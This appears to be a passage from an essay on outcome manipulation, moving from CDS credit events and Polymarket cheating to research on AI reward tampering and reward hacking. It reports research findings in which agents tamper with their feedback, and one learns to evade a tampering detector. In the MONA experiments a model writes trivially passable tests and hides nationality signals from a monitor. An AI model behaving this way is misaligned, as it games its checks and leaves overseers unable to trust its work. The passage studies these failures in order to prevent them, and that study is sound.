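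The next dispute was over the size of the payout. Arini Capital Management, a London hedge fund, had sold large amounts of protection on Ardagh. It was also one of Ardagh's biggest bondholders and, The Irish Times reported, was involved in securing the restructuring. Ardagh's secured bonds traded near face value, so protection buyers would have received very little if the auction had been limited to those bonds. Arini argued that the committee should leave out the unsecured bonds because they were already certain to become shares by the time of the credit event. Two rival funds replied that the bonds still existed at that point and became shares only later.

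Bloomberg's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh's Auction* (2026) reports that the committee rejected the challenge on January 9. Citi and the investment firm Pimco dissented, according to 9fin, a financial news service. By then, shares had replaced the bonds, so the committee had to work out how buyers could deliver the shares instead. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Ardagh Packaging Finance plc* (2026), a log of the case, lists more than a dozen meetings on this between mid-January and late February.

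The auction took place on March 11, 2026. *Arini Is Selling Part of a First-Loss Slice That Credit Events Spend* (Bawa, 2026) gives the final price as 33.875 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed about $66 million for every $100 million of protection. A month before the committee rejected Arini's challenge, Cadwalader's *Ardagh Restructuring Casts Doubt on CDS Protection Effectiveness* (2025) had quoted one of the firm's lawyers, who predicted that buyers would probably receive nothing.

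No evidence has emerged that Arini shaped the restructuring to protect its swaps, and many bondholders with no swaps supported the same terms. But a bondholder that has also sold protection would gain if a restructuring removed the cheapest debt before the auction. Neither the Credit Deterioration Requirement nor the rule on cheap bonds deals with this, because ISDA wrote both with protection buyers in mind.

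### Who decides, and what they can see

The committees shrank as their work grew harder, so each member's own position came to matter more. Each committee was originally designed to have 15 voting members. Thirteen voted on Russia in June 2022, and the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2026) on NFE Financing records votes from only 11, eight of them dealers and three investment firms.

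An independent review for ISDA, published as ISDA's *DC Review Report* (2024), led to a consultation on reform. ISDA (2024) listed proposals to make it easier for investment firms to join the committees, let outsiders submit arguments, and require committees to publish adequate reasons for every material decision. The last proposal would rule out another one-sentence finding like the one on Russian Railways. In July 2025, ISDA created a separate Governance Committee with the power to change the rules (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025), so the members who decide cases no longer control their own procedures.

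A reform begun in 2026 could matter most for arranged defaults. Committees have relied on information that is public or that someone can make public, which rarely includes a fund's CDS positions or its private correspondence with a company. In July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) told the committees to draft rules for receiving private information to help them decide credit events and which bonds are deliverable. Whoever supplies the information must be free to disclose it to the committee or its lawyers, so a protection seller who learned of a secret deal could pass on the evidence if no confidentiality agreement prevented it. The fund and the company that made the deal would have no reason to disclose it, and the 2019 guidance still does not oblige the committee to ask them.

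## 2018 onwards: formal accounts of AI agents that influence their own reward

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare AI training to contract drafting. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more. The designer writes a reward function, which sets the reward for each action in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this function as a contract and argue that, like most contracts, it will always be incomplete. Designers cannot foresee every situation, careful drafting takes time and money, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a program can learn from. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program circled a group of targets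 to collect points and never finished the race.

Contracts between people have the same gaps, but they usually work anyway because courts and customs supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and after its training someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because it is guided only by its reward function, which does not cover vases. A person whose contract did not cover vases either would walk around it. If they broke it, their employer might charge them for it or fire them, other employers might hear about it, and they would probably feel ashamed.

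Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict which actions a community would punish, and to count the punishment against those actions. They think writing the community's norms directly into the system is as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

Courts and norms protected Solus less than the vase example would suggest. New York's duty of good faith did not cover a fund outside the contract, and GSO gave way only after months of criticism. An AI agent is even harder to restrain in this way, because it has no money or reputation to lose unless its designer builds an equivalent into the training.

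In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure one task but not another, rewarding the first more strongly draws effort away from the second. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for being considerate to other drivers, so the designer may do better to reward speed less strongly, even though the car will then be somewhat slower.

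### From action to reward

The boat and the teachers leave the scoring alone and exploit what it rewards. An agent might also change the scoring itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate these cases with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each thing that matters and an arrow wherever one thing affects another. An action can reach the reward by three routes:

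- **Action → state of the world → reward.** The designer has this route in mind. An agent that games a badly chosen reward also uses it, by bringing about a state that the reward function scores too highly.
- **Action → reward function → reward.** The agent rewrites the program that computes its score, or influences the people who update that program.
- **Action → sensors → reward.** The agent feeds the reward function false information, for example by holding a picture in front of a camera.

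The last two routes are reward tampering. The bus driver who stops for coffee is an example of the first route, because the bus really is late. A driver who puts the station clock forward is an example of the third.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second route with a small grid world. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to set both rewards to +1 and then collect everything.

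Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define precisely when an agent has a reason to influence something. Take a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Now keep the recommended posts as they are, but give the user the opinions that some other set of posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. In general, an agent that follows its best policy (its rule for choosing actions) has such an incentive over a variable X if, for some action a,

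**E[U, with X as it would have been under a] ≠ E[U]**

where U is the total reward and E is the expected value. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) puts the test as a question: if the agent could choose how its decision affected X, separately from everything else the decision affects, would the choice matter? The incentive belongs to the set-up, so it can exist before any agent has learned to exploit it.

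An incentive over X is possible only if the arrows in the diagram lead from the action to X and on from X to the reward. Such a route does not prove that the incentive exists. The designer can therefore remove the incentive by cutting either every route from the action to X, so that the agent cannot affect X, or every route from X to the reward, so that affecting X does not change the reward.

Passwords and encryption are meant to block the first kind of route. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences will hold against increasingly capable agents, and mostly prefer to block the second. One way is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that a later change to the function adds nothing to its score. This works only if the change has no other useful effects, such as persuading other people to cooperate.

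An agent that foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change. This agent does not try to avoid the user, who corrects its reward function, and it then collects diamonds.

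ISDA's 2019 clause also depends on how an event came about, but a committee has to apply it after each default. Cutting a route by which an agent can influence its reward removes the gain from arranging the event, so it can work even if nobody would have noticed the manipulation.

### Feedback on a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for agents that can interfere with any feedback they receive. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor how good the second would be. Training then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the answer.

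To see why this helps, suppose an agent can either tidy a room, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the agent's next score. The agent currently presses the button half the time.

| Action under evaluation | Score if the agent has just taken that action | Average score if the agent took an independently drawn action |
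|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

Pressing the button looks far better than tidying under ordinary feedback. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points arrive just as often when the question is about tidying as when it is about pressing the button, so they cancel out and tidying stays one point ahead.

The method assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, whichever action the question is about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If the button added 10 points only to scores for pressing it, the average score for pressing would be 10 times the chance that the agent presses it. Pressing would then have the highest average score whenever the agent pressed the button more than one time in ten. They suspect that the method could still work if agents rarely choose tampering actions to begin with.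 The example supports this, but they did not prove it.

They tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected few apples. A version that learned from approval of single actions, without decoupling, tampered in 18 percent. Decoupling reduced this to 6 percent, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback did not pass through the blocks. Most of the improvement therefore came from using approval and no longer training the agent to plan ahead, rather than from decoupling.

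Another test in the same game showed that penalizing detected tampering can teach an agent to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent not used in its training. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

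Decoupled approval is demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge the long-term value of an action that nobody has taken. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards made these judgments over roughly 100 million steps of play. The results therefore show that the method works with good approval, but they do not show whether people could provide it.

### Rewarding only permitted effects

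Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut the routes selectively. Their method has four steps:

1. The designer identifies the "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Examples are a person's political beliefs and a market price.
2. The designer chooses a baseline, which is an estimate of how these parts would develop if the agent took some default action.
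3. For each action that the agent might take, a simulation works out the reward as if the delicate parts had followed the baseline, while everything else responds to the action.
4. The agent trains on that reward.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With the method, the simulation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

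The designer could have added a penalty for pushing people into rivers, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write the right penalty, such as a recommender that might change its users' politics. Decoupled approval is a special case of this method in which the feedback mechanism is the delicate part.

An agent with no reason to change something may still change it by accident, so the method assumes that the delicate parts can withstand side effects. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and compare it to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. User preferences lacked this stability in their own simulation, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

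The designer also needs a causal model accurate enough to work out what would have happened under the baseline. Experiments alone cannot provide such a model for effects over several steps. In the recommender simulation, where the model was available, the method added less than 15 percent to training time and reduced accuracy only slightly.

Settling a swap this way would have meant paying GSO what it would have received if it had never approached Hovnanian, so GSO would have gained nothing on its swaps from the deal. But someone would have had to estimate that amount, and GSO's payout would have differed from that of other protection buyers, whereas the auction exists to give everyone a single price.

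### Approval before the outcome

Path-specific objectives work only if the designer can say which parts of the world are delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does not require this, because it limits how far ahead the training looks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

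**reward now + expected later rewards**

and MONA replaces the second term:

**reward now + an overseer's approval of this step**

The overseer judges how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only where the overseer can see how each step helps. Training never credits earlier actions with later rewards, so the agent gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to collect.

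Farquhar and colleagues call that kind of scheme multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each insufficient alone but succeed together. Hovnanian's plan fits well, because the cheap 2040 notes triggered nothing by themselves and the missed payment would have been worth much less without them.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not written.

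A second experiment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then decided accordingly. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

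Both experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. They show that the method can work, but producing the approval is the harder problem. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's judgment with the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The hidden signals came back, because the model learned to send them to the copy. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, because the more it depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training.

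This limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because an overseer would have disapproved of it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Shorter steps are easier to check, but they need more approvals. The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer, and it may have picked up unwanted goals elsewhere in its training.

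Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since those could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring instead. But they warned against using a weak monitor as a training signal, because the cheating that survives training is the kind the monitor cannot detect. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines where approval should come from. It uses a game from the original MONA experiments, in which an agent should push one block into a hole monitored by a camera. The agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one of the blocks and then pushing both in. The paper reproduces the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA, and adds several ways of learning the approval signal. The game, a grid with two blocks, is much simpler than working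 on a real company's software.

### When part of the work goes unscored

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, return to Holmström and Milgrom's result and argue that reward hacking is unavoidable under five assumptions: quality has several aspects, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, the agent has limited effort to spend, and tools interact. Because tools interact, each new tool adds aspects of quality that involve the existing tools.

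They also assume that the agent behaves as if it gave each aspect of quality a weight. Let w be an aspect's true importance to the designer, r its weight in the evaluation, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent's weight is then

- **λr + (1 − λ)w** for an aspect that the evaluation scores;
- **(1 − λ)w** for an aspect that it does not.

The main proposition is that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into every unscored aspect, and that the designer gets less value than the same effort could have produced.

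For example, a designer might want a coding agent to write programs that pass their tests and are easy to maintain. The designer values both equally (w = 1 for each), but the evaluation scores only the tests (r = 1). The agent has 100 units of effort, and the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split gives each aspect effort in proportion to the square of its weight.

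| λ | Effort on tests | Effort on maintainability | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the agent ignores the score) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

In the second row, the tests' quality rises by about 26 percent while total quality falls by 5 percent. Someone who looked only at the score would think the agent had improved.

This example also contradicts Wang and Huang's conclusion that the agent will spend too little effort even on a scored aspect if the evaluation gives it less weight than the designer does. If r falls to 0.8 in the second row, the agent still spends about 76 units on the tests, well above the ideal 50, because the effort it withholds from maintainability can only go to the tests.

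The main proposition is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the evaluation gives unscored aspects no weight at all. In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's goal is a weighted sum of all the aspects, so an evaluation that reported that single number would cause no distortion. They argue against using one overall score for the whole job because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the distortion comes from what the evaluation leaves out or weighs wrongly, however many numbers it reports. In practice every evaluation leaves something out, so the assumption is realistic, but the result is then close to what Holmström and Milgrom had already shown.

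The newer part of Wang and Huang's paper concerns tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share of aspects that are scored falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but their proof assumes that distortion always rises as this share falls, which they have not shown.

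We can test this with the same square-root model. Suppose every aspect matters equally, λ is 0.5, and developers can score only five aspects per tool. The table shows how much of the achievable quality is lost.

| Tools | Share of aspects scored | Loss if each scored aspect keeps the same weight | Loss if the weight on each scored aspect rises as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.2 percent |
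| 100 | 10 percent | 3.5 percent | 45 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 80 percent |

In the third column, the loss eventually shrinks because the few scored aspects become too small a part of the job to draw much effort away from the rest. In the last column, the weight on each scored aspect rises in proportion as coverage falls, so the evaluation's total weight stays the same and the agent neglects most of its work. The prediction about tools therefore also assumes that developers train just as hard on a score as it covers less of the job. Developers who want high scores may well do so. Wang and Huang suggest testing the prediction directly by giving the same model more tools and measuring its work on aspects that the evaluation doesn't cover.

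In all these results, the agent does not alter the evaluation. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will do better by spending part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. A more capable agent is more useful to the designer up to that level, but further capability could leave the designer worse off. They acknowledge that they have only a partial argument for this.

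## 2025–2026: bettors who bring about the outcome they bet on

GSO's plan for Hovnanian took most of a year to arrange and required a $132.5 million loan. Prediction markets offer similar opportunities for far less time and money. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 30 percent. Dai and colleagues report that monthly trading on Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the main platforms, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Customers bet on the weather, the wording of speeches and the price of bitcoin five minutes from now. Somebody can cheaply change the outcome of many of these bets.

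### Saying the words

When Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, held its quarterly earnings call on October 30, 2025, people had bet on which words would be said during it. Chief executive Brian Armstrong told listeners he had been following the market during the call, and he ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the betting at $84,000. According to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*, Armstrong later said the idea came up spontaneously when a colleague posted a link to the market.

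There is no sign that Armstrong had placed a bet. He triggered the payout as a joke, and DL News found winning bettors thanking him. A rule against betting by Coinbase staff would not have protected the people who had bet that he would not say the words. Such a rule matters more for someone like the employee who drafts the chief executive's remarks, who has about as much control over the outcome and far less reputation to lose.

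### Heating the thermometer

Polymarket used a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. DL News reports that the recorded temperature shot up and quickly fell again on the evenings of April 6 and 15, 2026. One bettor staked $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that this bet was 20 times the bettor's usual size and that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. The bettor later deleted the account.

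Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France, the French weather service, had technicians examine the sensor's data and inspect the station. Météo-France then filed a criminal complaint, citing physical findings on one of its instruments. This is good evidence that someone interfered with the sensor, but it does not show who did it or whether the winning bettors were involved. The popular theory that somebody used a hair dryer or a lighter comes from online forums.

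If someone did heat the sensor, that was a form of reward tampering, because it raised the reading without making Paris warmer. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. The switch may hinder whoever had access to the first sensor, but the payout still depends on a single instrument. Bubblemaps spotted the anomaly by comparing stations. A contract could make the same comparison automatically by settling on the median of, say, five nearby stations, so that a cheat would have to heat at least three of them.

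### Voting on the answer

When traders challenge a proposed result on Polymarket, the dispute can go to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them.

In the spring of 2026 Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports more than $60 million in trading. On June 1 Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million. Two proposals to settle the market as "no" were challenged, and the dispute went to a vote. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, about 98.6 percent of the voting power backed "no" on June 3, even though the sale seemed to clearly meet the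 condition for "yes".

Two losing bettors sued a month later. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that Polymarket had added a clarification that in effect required public confirmation of the sale by May 31. The bettors call this a change of terms after the event. A deadline for evidence is sensible, because without one a market might have to wait indefinitely for news of a secret sale, but adding one once money is at stake is much less so.

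The clarification also changed how an insider could win. Someone at Strategy could arrange a tiny sale if the sale itself settles the market, or delay an announcement from Sunday to Monday if public confirmation settles it. Nobody has shown that anyone at Strategy bet on the outcome.

Members of the Determinations Committees can also have a financial stake in their decisions, but each has only one vote. With token voting, a bettor who wants a favourable ruling can buy more votes. The net cost may be lower than the price of the tokens, because the bettor can resell them after the vote. In the inequality (1 − p)(1 − q)L > k, the bettor can pay to reduce q, the chance that the judge refuses to count the event. The Defiant reports that critics consider token voting structurally unfit for large sums.

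The lopsided vote on Strategy doesn't settle whether that happened here, because voters would have agreed either if they all thought the clarification was binding or if a few large holders had the same bet. Other disputes have been about the meaning of ordinary words. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reported that a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement was "permanent".

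### Ten seconds of bitcoin trading

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window was at least as high as at the start. A new window opened every five minutes, day and night. The settlement price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, so nobody could fake it by tampering with one instrument. But a bettor could move the price by buying or selling enough bitcoin just before the window closed.

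Dai and colleagues looked for this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket introduced the five-minute contract, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the window. In windows where the bet was still close to even, the rise was about 3.9 times as large, and about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds. Traders acting on news would have moved the price for longer and had no reason to wait for a close bet.

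To find the windows most likely to contain manipulation, Dai and colleagues divided the net buying or selling in each window's last ten seconds by the typical amount in its earlier ten-second periods. They labelled the top tenth "manipulated". These were about 1,600 windows with a ratio of at least 16. The measure uses neither the odds on Polymarket nor the result. When a late burst went against a side that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent without a burst.

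The bursts were concentrated where they could change a payout, and their effect on the price soon faded. These patterns are better evidence of intent than the comparison above, because heavy late buying moves the price whatever the buyer's motive and would overturn some bets even if nobody intended it to.

Dai and colleagues reject the innocent explanation that professional traders who had sold Polymarket contracts were buying bitcoin to protect themselves. A contract that is almost certain to pay barely changes in value when bitcoin moves, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge, yet late bursts of orders reversed the expected outcome of many such contracts. A trader whose exposure builds up over five minutes would also normally hedge along the way, but the bitcoin orders arrived together at the end.

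### Who won and who lost

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, or trading account. They counted a wallet as a manipulator's if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in manipulated windows over eight weeks and roughly broke even in the other windows. Professional market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated windows, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

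The $8.2 million is an estimate of what manipulators might have earned, and nobody has traced the bitcoin orders on Binance to the winning wallets. The 821 wallets were selected because they won, so as a group they were bound to show a profit, and the remaining wallets were bound to show an equal loss because one bettor's gain is another's loss. Some of the 821 were probably just lucky, and lucky bettors would also tend to do no better than average in other windows.

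Contract holders may also lose money in a way that doesn't show up in any wallet's trades with a manipulator, according to the model in the same paper. Suppose you hold a contract that pays if bitcoin rises, the price is just below its starting level, and an ordinary buyer arrives in the last few seconds. In a market without manipulators, this purchase would bring the price back to its starting level and give you an even chance of winning. But if bitcoin traders suspect that late buyers are manipulators, they raise the price by less, and you probably lose. In the paper's numerical example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays only 47 percent of the time. Late buyers get a better price, so bitcoin looks easier to trade, even though its price has become less informative.

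### The older trick behind it

The strategy of betting on a price and then moving it comes from Kumar and Seppi's 1992 paper on contracts that settle in cash. Cash settlement makes the strategy attractive because the trader's bet can be large compared with the cost of moving the price.

In a hypothetical case, a trader holds 10,000 contracts that pay $1 each if bitcoin rises. Just before the close, the trader buys $1 million of bitcoin, which lifts the price by 0.03 percent and raises the chance of winning from 40 to 65 percent. The extra chance is worth $2,500. If the price falls all the way back before the trader can sell the bitcoin, the trader loses about $300 on it. The trader comes out about $2,200 ahead on average, before fees.

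In Kumar and Seppi's model, as Dai and colleagues summarise it, the losers are also the contract holders without special information, but market makers break even and prices stay as informative as before. In the newer model, market makers can profit and the asset's price becomes less informative.

### A longer window and an average price

Dai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to let more time pass before settlement. A late purchase can decide the bet only if the price is still close to its starting level, and the price tends to move further from that level the longer people trade. In their model, if informed traders place three in ten orders, a late purchase can decide the bet 46 percent of the time after two ordinary orders but only about 7 percent of the time after 20. Data from Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contract, which settled under the same rule, are consistent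 with this. The contract raised late order flow by only about 7 percent, with no detectable reversal afterwards.

The other remedy is to settle the bet on an average price. With a 60-second average in the example above, a purchase affecting only the last ten seconds would have to move the price six times as far. If that takes six times as much bitcoin, the trader buys $6 million worth and could lose $10,800, far more than the bet is worth. Repeating the original purchase every ten seconds would be cheaper, at about $1,800, and would still be profitable in this example, but it would give other traders a full minute to notice the artificial price and sell into it.

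The first version of the paper appeared on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. Polymarket announced on July 30 that it would switch to average prices, and from August 14 the five-minute contract used a 60-second average.

| | Feb 12 – Apr 8 | May 20 – Aug 6 | Aug 14 – Oct 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Rise in late order flow on Binance, compared with 2025 | 50 percent | 30 percent | 13 percent |
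| How often a strong favourite lost after a burst against it | 34 percent | 27 percent | 2.5 percent |
| How often a strong favourite lost in normal windows | 1.0 percent | 0.7 percent | 2.0 percent |

The 921 wallets that met the manipulator test in the middle period had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. After the switch they made $8,000. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because a group chosen for its winnings will usually do worse later. But the remaining bursts no longer overturned results or clustered in close contests. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that manipulators were spreading their purchases over the full minute. Polymarket seems to have largely fixed this contract with one change to its settlement rule.

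Averaging raises k, the cost of arranging the event, which ISDA's reforms had mostly left unchanged. The Credit Deterioration Requirement raised q, and the rule on cheap bonds reduced the payout L. With averaging, nobody has to judge why a trader bought bitcoin. Averaging works for prices because a price can take many values over a minute. It would not have stopped Armstrong, because saying "staking" is a yes-or-no event with nothing to average.

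### When the bettors also decide

Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das studied people who bet on a decision they help to make. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* describes a two-stage game in which Alice and Bob each receive a private hint about a yes-or-no question, have a chance to bet, and then vote. The contract they bet on is worth 1 if both vote yes, ½ if they split and 0 if both vote no. Alice always bets, but Bob bets only some of the time and votes according to his hint when he doesn't.

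Each bettor moves the market price and earns more the closer the new price is to the result, compared with the old one. Under one common rule, someone who moves the price from a to b earns

**(a − v)² − (b − v)²**

where v is the average vote. Suppose the price starts at 0.5, and Alice moves it to 0.75 and plans to vote yes. If Bob bets, he can do one of two things:

- move the price to 1 and vote yes, which earns him (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625;
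- move the price back to 0.5 and vote no, which earns him (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625.

At a price of 0.75, Bob is just willing to go along with Alice, who then earns 0.1875. If she pushed the price any higher, Bob would do better by voting no, and she would lose money. They can therefore share the profit without speaking to each other. Bob's vote no longer depends on his hint, and Alice's price shows only which answer she thought Bob's hint favoured.

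The final price in this case is exactly right because Bob sets it to match a result that he and Alice have fixed between them. The market would therefore score perfectly on accuracy, even though it reveals very little about the question they were voting on. Alice gives an honest forecast only when Bob is unlikely to bet. If she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that his hint is yes, the chance that he bets has to be below about 5 percent for her to forecast honestly.

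### Paying for forecasts without paying for sabotage

In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied how a sponsor could pay for good forecasts without ever rewarding a harmful act. Payments that meet this condition are expensive.

A company asks an employee for the probability p that a product will ship on time. It pays $100 × (1 − (p − v)²), where v is 1 if the product ships on time and 0 if it does not. An employee maximises the expected payment by forecasting honestly. If the true chance is 50 percent, the employee expects $75. But an employee who can sabotage the product could forecast 0, make sure it ships late, and collect $100.

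The company can remove this temptation by adding a $100 bonus if the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still pays best. The honest employee now expects $125, while the saboteur still gets $100. The company's maximum payout doubles from $100 to $200.

With many forecasters the cost grows much faster. A prediction market like Alice and Bob's limits costs by paying each person only for improving on the previous forecast. If the price starts at 0.5, the company pays at most $25 in total under this formula, however many people take part. But if the price is at 0.9, the next employee can sabotage the product, move the price to 0 and collect $81. One shared bonus doesn't help, because it cancels out when the market subtracts one forecaster's score from the next. The company has to offer a bonus to everyone who could sabotage the product, which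 in the worst case must be $200 each. For 100 employees, that is up to $20,000 to protect a market that would otherwise cost at most $25. Even these bonuses don't address the incentive of an employee with a larger bet elsewhere.

### Whether outcome-causing bets do any harm

People who can influence an event often know the most about it. Chakraborty and Das point out that bettors are sometimes well informed because they have this influence, so a market that excluded everyone with influence would lose some of its best forecasters.

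Supporters of prediction markets can also cite evidence that manipulation fails, but all of it concerns people who try to move the odds rather than change the outcome. Dai and colleagues review laboratory experiments in which other traders saw through a manipulator's bets, and historical cases in which prices soon recovered. In one theoretical model, a manipulator makes prices more accurate, because well-informed traders earn more by betting against the manipulator. If someone bets heavily on a candidate who is going to lose, others can profit by taking the other side, but not if the manipulator changes the result, because the odds that looked wrong then turn out to be right.

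Bets can also encourage people to bring about good outcomes. An employee who bets that a product will ship on time has another reason to finish it. But a colleague can bet on a delay in the same market, and one person can usually delay a product more easily than deliver it. If the company allowed bets only on success, it would hear less from employees who expect trouble, and their warnings may be the main reason to run the market.

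Small bets can matter when there are many of them. Roberts (2025), Fortune's cryptocurrency editor, noted that some people worried about the ethics of Armstrong's stunt, while others simply found it funny. An $84,000 market on buzzwords may seem too small to worry about, but the typical five-minute bitcoin market was not much bigger, with about 105,000 one-dollar contracts traded, and Polymarket opened 288 of those markets a day.

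## 2025–2026: AI agents that pass the check without doing the task

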